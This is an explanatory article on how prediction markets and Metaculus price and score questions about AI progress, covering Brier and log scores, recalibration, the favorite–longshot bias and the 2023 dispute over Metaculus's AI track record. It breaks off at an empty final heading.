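# Calibration and bias of prediction markets on AI progress

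## How AI questions are priced and how calibration is measured

In prediction markets on AI progress, people trade contracts on questions such as which company's model will lead a ranking next month, what score a model will reach on a test, or when general AI will arrive. Each contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Readers commonly treat the price as a probability, so they take a price of 30 cents on a one-dollar contract to mean a 30% chance.

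Polymarket and Kalshi, two of the main venues, are exchanges where people trade with real money. On Manifold, people trade play money with no cash value. Metaculus has no trading; it asks its users for probabilities and pools the answers. The four sites publish numbers that look alike despite these differences. People who use the numbers mostly want to know whether they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen.

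### What the questions ask

Most AI questions belong to one of five kinds, and a typical example of each shows how much they differ.

- Benchmark score: will any model solve at least 80% of the tasks in a named programming test by 30 June?
- Model ranking: which company's model will stand first on a public leaderboard at the end of next month? (The written rules on ties, and on which version of the leaderboard counts, can settle such a question by themselves.)
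- Release date: will a given laboratory make its next flagship model available before 1 October?
- Company or policy event: will a legislature pass a particular AI bill this year? Metaculus also counts funding for laboratories and export bans among its AI subjects.
- Arrival of general AI: Metaculus asks, "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?"

The last example does not have a Yes or No answer. Metaculus lets forecasters spread probability over a range of dates or values. If the question has open bounds, they can also put some probability on "later than the last date shown". Kalshi's contracts are all binary, so a question about a date or score has to be split into Yes/No claims, one for each threshold.

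Someone must also resolve each question as Yes, No or neither, using written rules called resolution criteria. Only administrators can do this on Metaculus. On Manifold, the person who created the market resolves it and may use personal judgment, though moderators overturn the result in exceptional cases. When the criteria do not cover what happened at all, Metaculus annuls the question and gives no scores, which also removes it from any calibration record.

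### How a price forms

Traders set the prices on Polymarket and Kalshi. Each exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. The best bid is the highest price a buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price a seller will accept. In an example from Polymarket, the best bid for Yes is 34 cents and the best ask is 40 cents. The site displays the midpoint, 37 cents, as a probability of 37%, although a buyer would pay 40 cents and a seller would receive 34. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead, which may be old in a quiet market.

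A new market has no price until a bid for Yes and a bid for No add up to a dollar. If one user bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No, Polymarket turns their combined dollar into one Yes share and one No share. Yes and No prices stay linked after that, because a bid for Yes is also an offer to sell No. Kalshi's *The Orderbook* shows a contract with a Yes bid of 71 cents and a Yes ask of 74, which are equivalent to a No ask of 29 cents and a No bid of 26.

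Prices move when people who disagree with them trade. A trader who puts an event at 50% and can buy Yes at 40 cents expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, and has reason to keep buying until the cheap offers run out. Fees reduce that gain. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) gives Kalshi's fee per contract as 7 cents times p(1 − p), before rounding up, where p is the price in dollars. That comes to 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract and a third of a cent on a 5-cent one. The fee on the 5-cent contract is a larger share of the price (6.7% against 3.5%), so a small mispricing of an unlikely event may not be worth correcting.

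An order book works only if traders have someone to trade against, and a question about an obscure benchmark may attract nobody. Manifold therefore uses an automated market maker, a program that will always sell either side of the question at a price set by a formula. Manifold first matches an incoming trade with any standing orders from other users, and the program fills the rest. The fee for creating a market is paid in mana, the site's play money, and goes into the program's pool.

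*Designing Prediction Markets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out a simple rule of this type. The program holds a pool of Yes shares and No shares. The price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total, and every trade must leave the product of the two numbers unchanged. Suppose the pool holds 100 of each, which gives a price of 0.50, and a trader spends 50 mana on Yes:

1. The program turns the 50 mana into 50 new Yes and 50 new No shares, and the pool now holds 150 of each.
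2. The product has to return to 100 × 100 = 10,000. With 150 No shares in the pool, only 66.7 Yes shares can stay, so the trader receives the other 83.3.
3. The new price is 150 / (150 + 66.7) = 0.69.

This single 50-mana bet moved the displayed probability from 50% to 69%. With 1,000 shares of each kind in the pool, it would have moved the probability only to about 52%, because the larger pool has more liquidity, meaning people can trade more without moving the price much. The same 69% can therefore reflect one person's bet in one market and a long period of trading among hundreds of people who disagreed in another.

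### How Metaculus differs

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site is not a prediction market, because its forecasters enter probabilities without buying shares or staking money. The site publishes the Community Prediction, a median of its users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight.

The site's documentation gives an example. Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. When Cedar joins with 20%, it falls to 60%, the middle value. When Bailey later withdraws, it falls to 50%. If Alex had become nearly certain while all three were forecasting, and had moved from 80% to 99%, the median would have stayed at 60%. On an exchange, Alex could have bought more contracts and pushed the price up. Confident people can therefore influence a market price more than a median by staking more money, which helps the forecast if they are right and harms it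 if they are wrong.

Metaculus often splits ranking questions such as "Which company will lead?" into one subquestion per company, and the median forecasts don't have to add up to 100%. It is worth checking their sum before comparing them with market prices.

Metaculus has no stakes, so it relies on scores (and, in tournaments, on prize money that depends on scores). The scoring rule has to be "proper", which means that forecasters get their best average score by stating what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that a simple rule can fail this test. If the score is just the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average and a dishonest answer of 5% scores 0.80. The site therefore builds on the log score, which is the natural logarithm of that probability. Under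 the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the 5% answer.

The site publishes two versions of the log score. The Baseline score rescales it so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. For a binary question, the formula is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's. Both scores average over the whole time a question is open, so early forecasts count too. A study of market prices may instead use the price at a single moment, and the market will look very accurate if that moment is the day before resolution.

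### Calibration, Brier score and skill

Most published comparisons use the Brier score, which is easier to interpret than the log score and more forgiving of a confident error. Write p for the forecast on a question and o for its outcome, 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Then:

Calibration: among all questions given probability p, the share that resolve Yes equals p.

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Base rate r = number of questions that resolve Yes / number of questions

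Skill score = 1 − Brier score / [r(1 − r)]

The term r(1 − r) is the Brier score of someone who forecasts the base rate, r, every time. A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A skill score of 0 means the forecasts were no better than the base rate.

Here are ten invented AI questions with the forecasts of an invented forecaster, Ruth.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | (p − o)² |
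|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes 80% on a programming benchmark by June | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Lab A leads the leaderboard at month's end | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Lab B releases its next model by July | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Lab C publishes its model's weights by July | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| The legislature passes an AI bill this year | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A model doubles the record on a mathematics benchmark | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
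| Lab D leads the leaderboard at month's end | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Lab E replaces its chief executive this year | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A regulator blocks a model's release this year | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| An expert panel declares that general AI has arrived | 20% | No | 0.04 |

Ruth gave 60% to five questions, and three of them (60%) resolved Yes. She gave 20% to the other five, and one (20%) resolved Yes, so she is perfectly calibrated. The last column adds up to 2.00, which over ten questions gives a Brier score of 0.20. Four of the ten questions resolved Yes, so forecasting the base rate of 0.4 on every question would score 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Her skill score is 1 − 0.20/0.24, or 0.17, which is slightly better than the base rate.

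Three other people forecast the same ten questions. Tom says 40% on every question. Ines says 60% on the four questions that will resolve Yes and 40% on the six that will not. Karl sorts the questions as Ruth does, but says 95% where she says 60% and 5% where she says 20%.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.04 |
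| Tom | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ines | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Karl | 0.27 | −0.14 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Tom is calibrated, since exactly 40% of the events he put at 40% happened, but his forecasts are useless because he cannot tell a likely event from an unlikely one. Ines has the best score of the four even though she is badly calibrated. Everything she put at 60% happened and nothing she put at 40% did, so anyone who had noticed this pattern could have used her forecasts to call every question correctly. Karl knows as much as Ruth does, but he is so overconfident that he scored worse than he would have by answering 50% every time.

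The last two columns come from a standard way to split the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + r(1 − r)

Miscalibration is the average squared distance between each stated probability and the share of Yes outcomes among the questions that received it. Discrimination is the average squared distance between those shares and the base rate. (The literature calls these terms "reliability" and "resolution", but "resolution" here does not refer to resolving a question.) The two can diverge on real data as sharply as they do for Ines. In Le's figures for Kalshi, political contracts have the worst miscalibration of six subject areas, 0.024 against 0.001 or less elsewhere. They also have the highest discrimination and the best Brier score, 0.119 against 0.185 for sports, so a ranking by Brier score alone would have hidden their miscalibration.

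Ten questions are too few to establish calibration. Even if a forecaster's 60% forecasts are exactly right, a set of five will produce exactly three Yes outcomes only about 35% of the time. Brier scores also depend on the difficulty of the questions. If an event has probability p, even an ideal forecaster expects a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.21 at 30%. Metaculus uses this point to argue that a score not far below 0.25 need not mean guesswork. The arithmetic supports that argument, but it also means that a low score may reflect easy questions. Some authors sum the squared errors over both the Yes and the No side. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* notes that this doubles every value, so a constant 50% forecast scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

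For questions about a date or a benchmark score, Metaculus uses the continuous ranked probability score. A forecast distribution implies a Yes/No forecast for every possible threshold ("by 2027?", "by 2028?", and so on), and the score is the average of their Brier scores. Lower is again better, but the baseline is not 0.25, because a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the range gets many of the outer thresholds nearly right.

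### Recalibrating a price

If a source errs in a regular way, its readers can correct for the error. The usual tool is logistic recalibration. It works on the logit of a probability, which is the logarithm of the odds: logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. The logit of 0.50 is 0, that of 0.70 is 0.85, and that of 0.30 is −0.85. The formula is a straight line on this scale:

logit P(Yes) = a + b × logit(price)

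Le fits a and b by logistic regression to past prices and their outcomes. Prices need no correction if a is 0 and b is 1. The intercept, a, measures whether prices lean toward Yes or No. With b = 1 and a = −0.5, a price of 0.70 corresponds to a true frequency of 0.59 and a price of 0.50 to 0.38, as would happen if traders were too ready to buy Yes. The recalibration slope, b, is above 1 when prices are underconfident, meaning too close to 50%, and below 1 when they are overconfident, meaning too close to 0% or 100%.

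Take a price of 0.70 with a = 0 and b = 1.83, the slope that Le finds for political contracts on Kalshi about a week before they close:

1. The odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, and their logarithm is 0.847.
2. Multiplied by 1.83, this becomes 1.55.
3. The corrected odds are e^1.55, about 4.7 to 1, and 4.7/5.7 is about 0.83.

So the 70-cent contract should count as roughly an 83% chance. By symmetry, a 30-cent contract falls to about 17%, and a 50-cent contract stays at 50%. The same method can also move prices toward 50%. In the last hour before closing, Kalshi's weather contracts have a slope of 0.69, which lowers a 70-cent contract to a 64% chance.

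Applying the 1.83 slope to AI contracts would be a mistake, because Le's six subject areas on Kalshi are sports, politics, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment, and the slopes differ too much between them to infer one for AI. Le also leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95, where contracts on dramatic AI events often trade. Contracts that depend on the same event are not separate evidence either. For example, ten contracts on ten companies' chances of topping one leaderboard are closer to one observation than to ten. When Le accounts for this dependence, the standard errors of the slopes are about fifty times as large as a naive calculation gives.

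The best recalibration fit to Karl's record is a = −0.49 and b = 0.30, which turns his 95% forecasts into 60% and his 5% forecasts into 20%. These match Ruth's forecasts, so his Brier score becomes 0.20, the same as hers. No values of a and b can bring his score down to Ines's 0.16, because the formula stretches or shifts probabilities without changing which questions get the higher ones. Recalibration cannot improve Tom's forecasts.

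The favorite–longshot bias is traders' tendency to price unlikely outcomes too high and likely ones too low. When the intercept is near zero, the bias appears as a recalibration slope above 1. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) report it on Kalshi as a whole in *Makers and Takers*.

### Why a price need not equal the average belief

Polymarket tells users in its documentation that a price directly represents the market's belief. The economist Charles Manski examined what a price could mean when traders disagree in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005). His answer gives one reason to expect a favorite–longshot bias even when traders are sensible.

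In Manski's model, each trader has a fixed budget and cares only about expected profit. Traders therefore bet their whole budget on Yes if their own probability is above the price, and on No if it is below. Suppose a share s of the money is on Yes at price π. That money buys s/π Yes contracts, and the rest buys (1 − s)/(1 − π) No contracts. Each Yes contract must be matched with a No contract, so the two amounts must be equal, which happens only when s = π. At a price of 70 cents, 70% of the money therefore belongs to traders who think the event is more than 70% likely.

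This only loosely constrains the average belief. The 70% might think the chance is 71% while everybody else thinks it is zero, which makes the average about 50%. Or they might be certain of the event while the others think the chance is 69%, which makes the average about 91%. In general, the mean belief can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². The range is 25% to 75% for a contract at 50 cents, and about 0.3% to 9.8% for one at 5 cents.

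The bias appears with ordinary distributions of belief. Suppose traders' estimates for a long-shot AI event are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, with an average of 10%. Manski's condition then gives a price of 16.7 cents. At that price, a sixth of the money is on Yes and five sixths is on No, and the doubters have spent their budgets, so they can't push the price lower. For a likely event, with estimates spread evenly between 80% and 100%, the price is 83 cents and the average belief is 90%. If the averages are right, both prices are too close to 50%.

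How much of this applies to a real market depends on how people bet. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replace the all-or-nothing gamblers with cautious traders who value money logarithmically, so that each further dollar matters less the more they have. Each trader buys an amount proportional to their wealth times the gap between their belief and the price. When purchases equal sales, the price is exactly the average belief, weighted by wealth, which would be 10 cents in the long-shot example above. With other common degrees of caution, the price typically stays within a percentage point of that average if beliefs span ten percentage points. The gaps are largest in Manski's case. Traders less cautious than the logarithmic kind pull prices toward 50 cents, and more cautious ones push them toward the extremes.

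Wolfers and Zitzewitz also test the idea on the 2004 US presidential election. On its eve, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls showed that 62% of the public thought he was the likelier winner. Under every combination of preferences and belief distributions they tried, the average belief that fit both figures was close to 55%. But the gap between price and average belief is smallest near 50 cents, as they acknowledge, and widens as the price nears 0 or 100 cents or as opinions become more spread out. A contract on general AI arriving within the year would probably have a price further from 50 cents and a wider spread of opinions than the Bush contract.

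None of this applies to Metaculus in the same way, because the Community Prediction summarizes stated beliefs directly. But it is a median, so it can also differ from the mean belief. If Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, the median is 60% and the mean is 53%.

*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, was an early reply that said Manski's argument misses the point. It argues that defenders of these markets consider the price a good predictor of the event, perhaps the best one, and that Manski offers no way of combining what traders know that predicts better. This seems right, since a price can be well calibrated without matching the traders' average opinion, but it doesn't answer the long-shot example. If the event happens 10% of the time, a price of 16.7 cents is a poor forecast by the defenders' own standard, and a reader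 who knew the slope could have corrected it.

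## Four views on whether these probabilities can be trusted

People who follow AI forecasts closely disagree about what kind of error to expect, which a reader has to know before correcting a price. The dispute sharpened in 2023, when Metaculus users noticed that the site's forecasts had scored much worse on some AI questions than on its questions as a whole. Some concluded that the AI forecasts were almost worthless, while the site's staff defended them as imperfect but useful. Other analysts looked for regular errors that a reader could correct. Still others think the record of resolved questions is mostly irrelevant, because the questions that matter for planning are about the distant future and haven't resolved.

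### Imperfect but clearly informative

Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) traces the general case for crowd forecasts to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices gather knowledge scattered among many people better than a central planner can. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars wrote that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". In AI markets, one trader might know about chip deliveries and another might have run a new model on a hard benchmark. Neither would necessarily publish a forecast, but both can profit by trading on what they know, which moves the price.

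Metaculus offers no trading profits, so its staff defend its forecasts by citing their track record. In 2023 Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus reviewed the site's resolved AI questions, 64 with Yes/No answers and 88 that asked for a value in a continuous range. The forecasts beat a naive baseline on both kinds. Mühlbacher and his colleagues suspect that AI questions are harder than most, which would partly explain why the site scores worse on them than on other questions.

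They also tested how much luck could matter by assuming that the average Community Prediction gave the true probability for every Yes/No question, then randomly simulating the outcomes many times. In nearly a quarter of the simulations, the predictions scored worse than they had on the actual outcomes. The record is therefore compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it, and the authors don't claim that they are enough.

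A simpler defense is that people need some estimate, and the alternatives are worse. One commenter in the forum thread *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* would trust Metaculus over a Twitter feed or a newspaper op-ed on any topic they knew little about, and would drop it "in an instant" for a better source. Gabriel Mukobi's defense, in a comment on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), is more modest. Mukobi regards such forecasts as rough averages of what informed people think, and says that nobody should defer to them but that tracking how they change over time is useful.

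*Calibration City*, a project by the pseudonymous developer wasabipesto, provides broader support by comparing the records of Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. The developer concluded that prediction markets are "pretty well calibrated", but hesitated to publish an overall score for any site because the questions differ so much between sites. The finding covers all subjects together, so it doesn't show whether AI is an exception.

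### Barely better than knowing nothing

The critics think AI is the exception. In Metaculus's "artificial intelligence" category, the Community Prediction had scored only a little better than a constant forecast of 50%. Guy Raveh commented on Leong's post that the site's forecasts of general AI give no more information than flipping a coin to choose between two periods. Mukobi asked what baseline Raveh was using, since spreading probability evenly over future years would obviously do worse. Raveh replied that there is no "default distribution" to compare with.

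In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo added figures from the site's track record. Community Predictions on AI questions did about as badly as a constant forecast of 50%, or worse, when the site scored them six months or more before resolution. Grilo did not think readers should therefore ignore the forecasts. The six-month figure is based on only 21 questions.

The critics also expect poor results because general AI has never arrived before, so forecasters have no base rate like the one past elections provide for an election forecast. A skeptic in the *Do short timelines* thread says that nobody has ever shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods for such an event. The skeptic compares the problem to forecasting a single month's US payroll figures, which are so noisy that no pool of economists does it well. If Metaculus and a newspaper both produce pure noise, both are worthless,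 even though the Metaculus forecasters are honest and doing their best. The skeptic adds that people five years earlier would have misjudged AI in both directions, expecting too much of self-driving cars and too little of image generation.

The other commenter replied that some people had done much better than most, and recalled dinner parties in late 2018 and early 2019 where guests already discussed whether predicting text might lead to general intelligence. This is weak evidence because it selects the successful forecasters in hindsight. It also does little to defend the Community Prediction, because a well-informed minority whose forecasts are far from everyone else's hardly moves the median.

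Metaculus has a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the result away from 50%. It scored much better than the Community Prediction on the same AI questions, according to Grilo's figures. If that gap is real, the forecasters collectively knew more than their median showed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they knew almost nothing.

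Prize money does not seem to have solved the problem. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) analyzed forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned, with cash rewards for accuracy. The forecasts "narrowly" beat chance and did worse than Metaculus's average on questions of the same type. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder or attracted less or lower-quality effort.

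### Informative, with errors that readers can correct

Prieto's main finding supports a more hopeful position. On average, the tournament's forecasts were neither too high nor too low, but only because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. A reader who knew this could have raised the benchmark forecasts and lowered the others. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a similar pattern in a tournament on existential risk. Both domain experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off.

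The best-known systematic error in market prices is the favorite–longshot bias. Researchers who study it ask under which conditions prices are wrong. Le concludes that what a price means depends on what people trade, when, and in what amounts, so Kalshi's political prices and its last-hour weather prices need opposite corrections.

Whether such a correction extends to AI depends partly on what causes the bias. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) describes two leading explanations. Bettors may overestimate small probabilities, or they may judge them correctly and accept a poor average return for a small chance of a large payoff. Either tendency should persist when people bet on other subjects, including AI.

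Their data from Polymarket fit neither explanation well. The full pattern of losses on long shots and gains on favorites is missing in sports, where a general misjudgment of probabilities should also appear. Accounts that regularly buy long shots lose at about the same rate as other buyers of long shots, so the losses don't come from a group of thrill-seekers. The same long-shot purchases lose money on average if every contract has equal weight, but make money if the researchers first combine the contracts that belong to one event, such as a single leaderboard.

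All this is another reason not to adjust AI prices using a correction estimated from other subjects. When Le left out a whole subject and tried to predict its bias from the others, the predictions were poor.

Metaculus already corrects the Metaculus Prediction by pushing it away from 50%. According to Metaculus, this aggregate beat the Community Prediction on AI questions with Yes/No answers but did slightly worse on questions about a range of values. Mühlbacher explained that forecasters had been overconfident on the worst of the range questions, and the adjustment increased that overconfidence.

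### Accurate on the wrong questions

It is possible to accept that crowd forecasts are well calibrated and still doubt that they help with long-term planning. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give the fullest version of this argument. Their review for RAND, a policy research organization, appeared in April 2026. It synthesizes published work and adds no new data. (Language models wrote most of the text under the researchers' direction, and the researchers checked it.)

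The review credits prediction platforms with reacting quickly to news and with strong calibration on short, well-specified questions. Its doubts concern the step from there to general AI:

- Traders' money stays tied up until a question resolves, which discourages them from betting on an event decades away.
- Nobody can cleanly resolve "reaching AGI", so the platforms substitute concrete tests. These are narrower than what most people mean by general AI and easier to pass, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier than those in expert surveys.
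- The participants may overrepresent technologists with a particular outlook.
- Some traders have stakes in AI companies and may want to move a price in order to influence what the public expects. Where few people trade, as on distant questions, someone with enough money can do it.
- Good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

These objections do not apply equally to every site. Metaculus users stake no money, so none is tied up and nobody can buy a higher forecast. On an exchange, having money tied up also makes manipulation harder to correct. Other traders can profit by betting against a manipulator, but on a contract about 2040 they may have to wait until 2040 to be paid.

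Sarma and colleagues suggest that skill at short-term forecasting may not transfer to unprecedented events. They cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. The inference is loose. Lasting disagreement means that at least one group is wrong, but short-term skill could still indicate which. The review offers stronger evidence in the median Metaculus forecast for general AI, which moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Good forecasters do update on new information, but anyone who had built a plan around the 2020 figure would have had to start again.

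Ryan Kidd, who regularly consults Manifold and Metaculus when making decisions, expressed the same worry. Kidd gave $2,000 to wasabipesto's project, partly in the hope that it would track the accuracy of AI forecasts, but cautioned that the AI questions of most interest might be long-horizon ones, "not well-represented by the calibration of short-horizon, closed markets". The developer agreed, and added that there was still plenty to learn.

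A calibration record includes only questions that have resolved. A question on whether something will happen by 2045 can resolve before then only if the event happens or something rules it out. Until 2045, the long-range questions in the record will therefore be an unrepresentative sample.

The Asterisk essay, written by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus and self-described optimist about prediction markets, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Most real-money AI markets are about which laboratory will have the top model on a certain date. Kalshi's weekly version relies on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, which the author says AI experts do not consider credible. A company choosing a supplier or an official drafting a regulation would learn little from such prices, even if they were better calibrated.

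### Where the views part

**The right baseline.** Calling forecasts "barely better than chance" means little without defining chance and saying how large a gain to expect. Prieto found that about 70% of the tournament's forecasts beat an even spread of probability over the possible answers. Mühlbacher replied that even a perfect forecast of the total of two dice would beat an even spread only two times in three, because it gives low probabilities to rare totals such as 2 and 12, which sometimes come up.

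The same argument arises outside AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* responds to a study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only a few percent. In the study's sports data, adding the teams' win–loss records to a model based only on which team was at home reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points. The market reduced it by another 0.4 points, which is small relative to the total error but half the improvement from adding the win–loss records.

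**The direction of error.** Readers can correct for a bias only if it lasts. Mühlbacher asked Prieto how likely the underestimate of benchmark progress was to recur in a new set of questions, and later evidence is mixed. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in its survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Raising the benchmark forecasts to correct for the earlier bias would have made them too high.

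**Thin trading and distance.** Le finds that prices are closer to 50% the further they are from resolution. Prieto found that forecasts on questions about two years from resolution were not clearly less accurate than those on questions less than a year away. Both can be true because Le studied market prices and Prieto studied forecasts made without trading. Neither result covers questions decades from resolution. The Asterisk analysis found that heavier trading was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. If that holds for AI, thin trading would matter most on the long-running questions that planners care about.

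**Wording.** In March 2023 Metaculus forecasters expected "weak" general AI in a little over two years. Erich Grunewald pointed out under Leong's post that they were really forecasting a list of tests, including learning an old Atari game. David Mathers added that such tests matter little except as stand-ins for the transformative changes people care about. So a forecast could be right about the tests and still badly mislead someone who read only the question's title. Those who defend the forecasts and those who doubt their use for planning may both be correct, because they have different questions in mind.

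**Whether accuracy carries over.** The Metaculus staff argue that accuracy on smaller questions matters because forecasters who are wrong about, for example, access to hardware are likely to be wrong about when general AI will arrive. They concede that accuracy on the smaller questions may not be enough. A direct test would compare forecasts made years before an AI question resolved with forecasts made months before. Grilo's 2023 list of the site's figures included only one AI question with a score for forecasts made three years before it resolved.

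## How resolved AI questions compare with their forecasts

In March 2023, Metaculus's public track record page gave the Community Prediction a Brier score of 0.126 on all questions and 0.237 on those in the category "Artificial intelligence". A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. Metaculus responded with results from a larger sample of 64 Yes/No AI questions, on which the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction, its weighted aggregate, scored 0.182.

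### The 18 questions behind the 2023 dispute

The two sides were scoring different sets of questions, because Metaculus files AI questions under several overlapping categories and the critics had looked at only one. *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) lists the scores for each category in April 2023. By then the disputed score had fallen slightly, from 0.237 to 0.234.

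| Category | Resolved Yes/No questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Machine Learning | 45 | 0.210 | 0.166 |
| Artificial intelligence | 46 | 0.234 | 0.175 |
| AI ambiguity series | 7 | 0.203 | 0.051 |
| AI Milestones | 7 | 0.219 | 0.091 |
| Any of these | 64 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
| All Metaculus questions | 1,735 | 0.127 | 0.122 |

The sample of 64 contains the 46 questions from the critics' category and 18 others. The averages imply that the Community Prediction scored about 0.149 on those 18, much better than on the other 46. The larger sample is fairer, because questions filed under "AI and Machine Learning" are also about AI. But adding 18 questions changes the result so much that neither figure is a stable estimate of how well Metaculus forecasts AI.

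Grilo's score of 0.160 for the Metaculus Prediction is also lower than the 0.182 that Metaculus reports. The two figures may come from different points in time, because Grilo gives 0.182 as the score one tenth of the way through each question's life. While a question was open, readers could see only the Community Prediction, not the Metaculus Prediction.

Grilo also tested a less crude baseline than a constant 50%. This rule uses only how earlier questions in the same categories resolved. If y of n earlier questions resolved Yes, it forecasts (y + 1)/(n + 2) for the new question. The rule scored 0.248 on the AI questions and 0.247 on all questions, hardly better than a constant 50%. The Community Prediction's score was about 15% lower than the rule's on AI questions and 49% lower on all questions. The critics were therefore right that the crowd added much less on AI than elsewhere, although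 it did add something.

Grilo also notes that a Brier score of 0.210 is equivalent to giving 54% to every event that happened and 46% to every event that did not. Grilo doubts that replacing 50% with 46% or 54% would usually change a decision, but adds that the gain will be larger on some questions than on others. A crowd can score 0.210 by being very informative about a few questions and useless on the rest, and it would still be worth consulting about those few.

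Metaculus appears to have done better on the 88 questions that asked for a value or a date. The Community Prediction's continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, which is 44% lower than the 0.172 for a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the permitted range. On the Yes/No questions, its score was 17% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast. An even spread is easy to beat, though, because it treats a benchmark score far below the current record as being as likely as one just above it, which nobody who follows AI would do. A forecast that extended last year's trend would be a better baseline, but the Metaculus analysis does not include one.

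### How much 64 questions can show

Suppose a perfect forecaster faces 64 independent questions, each with a true probability of either 25% or 75%, and states that probability every time. The more likely outcome occurs three times in four and gives a squared error of 0.0625, while the other outcome gives 0.5625. The expected Brier score is 0.1875, and the standard deviation of a single question's score is 0.217. Over 64 questions the standard error is 0.217/√64, or 0.027, so the forecaster would score between about 0.13 and 0.24 in 95% of such samples.

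Every figure in the dispute, from 0.160 to 0.237, falls inside that range. By a similar calculation, the Community Prediction's score of 0.207 is better than the 0.25 for a constant 50% forecast by a little under two standard errors. The Yes/No record therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that the forecasts were informative. On the numeric questions, Metaculus resampled its 88 results many times and found less than a 0.1% chance of a score as bad as the even spread's.

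Calibration is harder to establish than accuracy, because each probability level needs enough questions of its own. If the 64 questions are divided evenly into ten bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), each bin has 6.4 questions. The standard error of the share that resolves Yes is the square root of p(1 − p)/6.4:

| True probability in the bin | Standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | ±39 points |
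| 70% | 18 points | ±36 points |
| 10% | 12 points | ±23 points |

The margins are approximate because each bin holds a whole number of questions. With six questions that each have a true probability of 70%, anything from two to six Yes outcomes is unremarkable, because the total falls in that range 99% of the time. Detecting a ten-point error in the middle bin would take nearly 100 questions in that bin alone, or close to 1,000 in all. Metaculus plotted its own bins with 50% confidence intervals and found that about half of the intervals crossed the line of perfect calibration. A calibrated source would produce that result, but with so few questions, many badly calibrated sources would too.

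Metaculus's simulation, in which a calibrated crowd scored worse than the actual one nearly a quarter of the time, is also more lenient than it seems, because it treats the average of the Community Prediction over a question's life as the question's true probability. A forecast can be calibrated at every moment without its average being calibrated. For example, if a question asks whether a coin will land heads, and the coin is tossed halfway through the question's life, a calibrated forecast is 50% before the toss and 100% afterwards if the coin lands heads. The average is then 75%, yet every question with that average resolves Yes.

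In this example, the calibrated forecaster's real score, averaged over time, is 0.125. A simulation that draws the outcome from the 75% average has an expected score of at least 0.19, because the simulated coin sometimes lands tails after the forecaster has seen heads. Simulated crowds therefore score worse than calibrated crowds really would, which makes the actual crowd look better by comparison. The size of this effect depends on how much the AI forecasts moved while the questions were open. The effect weakens the evidence that the score of 0.207 is compatible with good calibration, but it does not show that the forecasts were miscalibrated.

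### Other Metaculus scores, before and since

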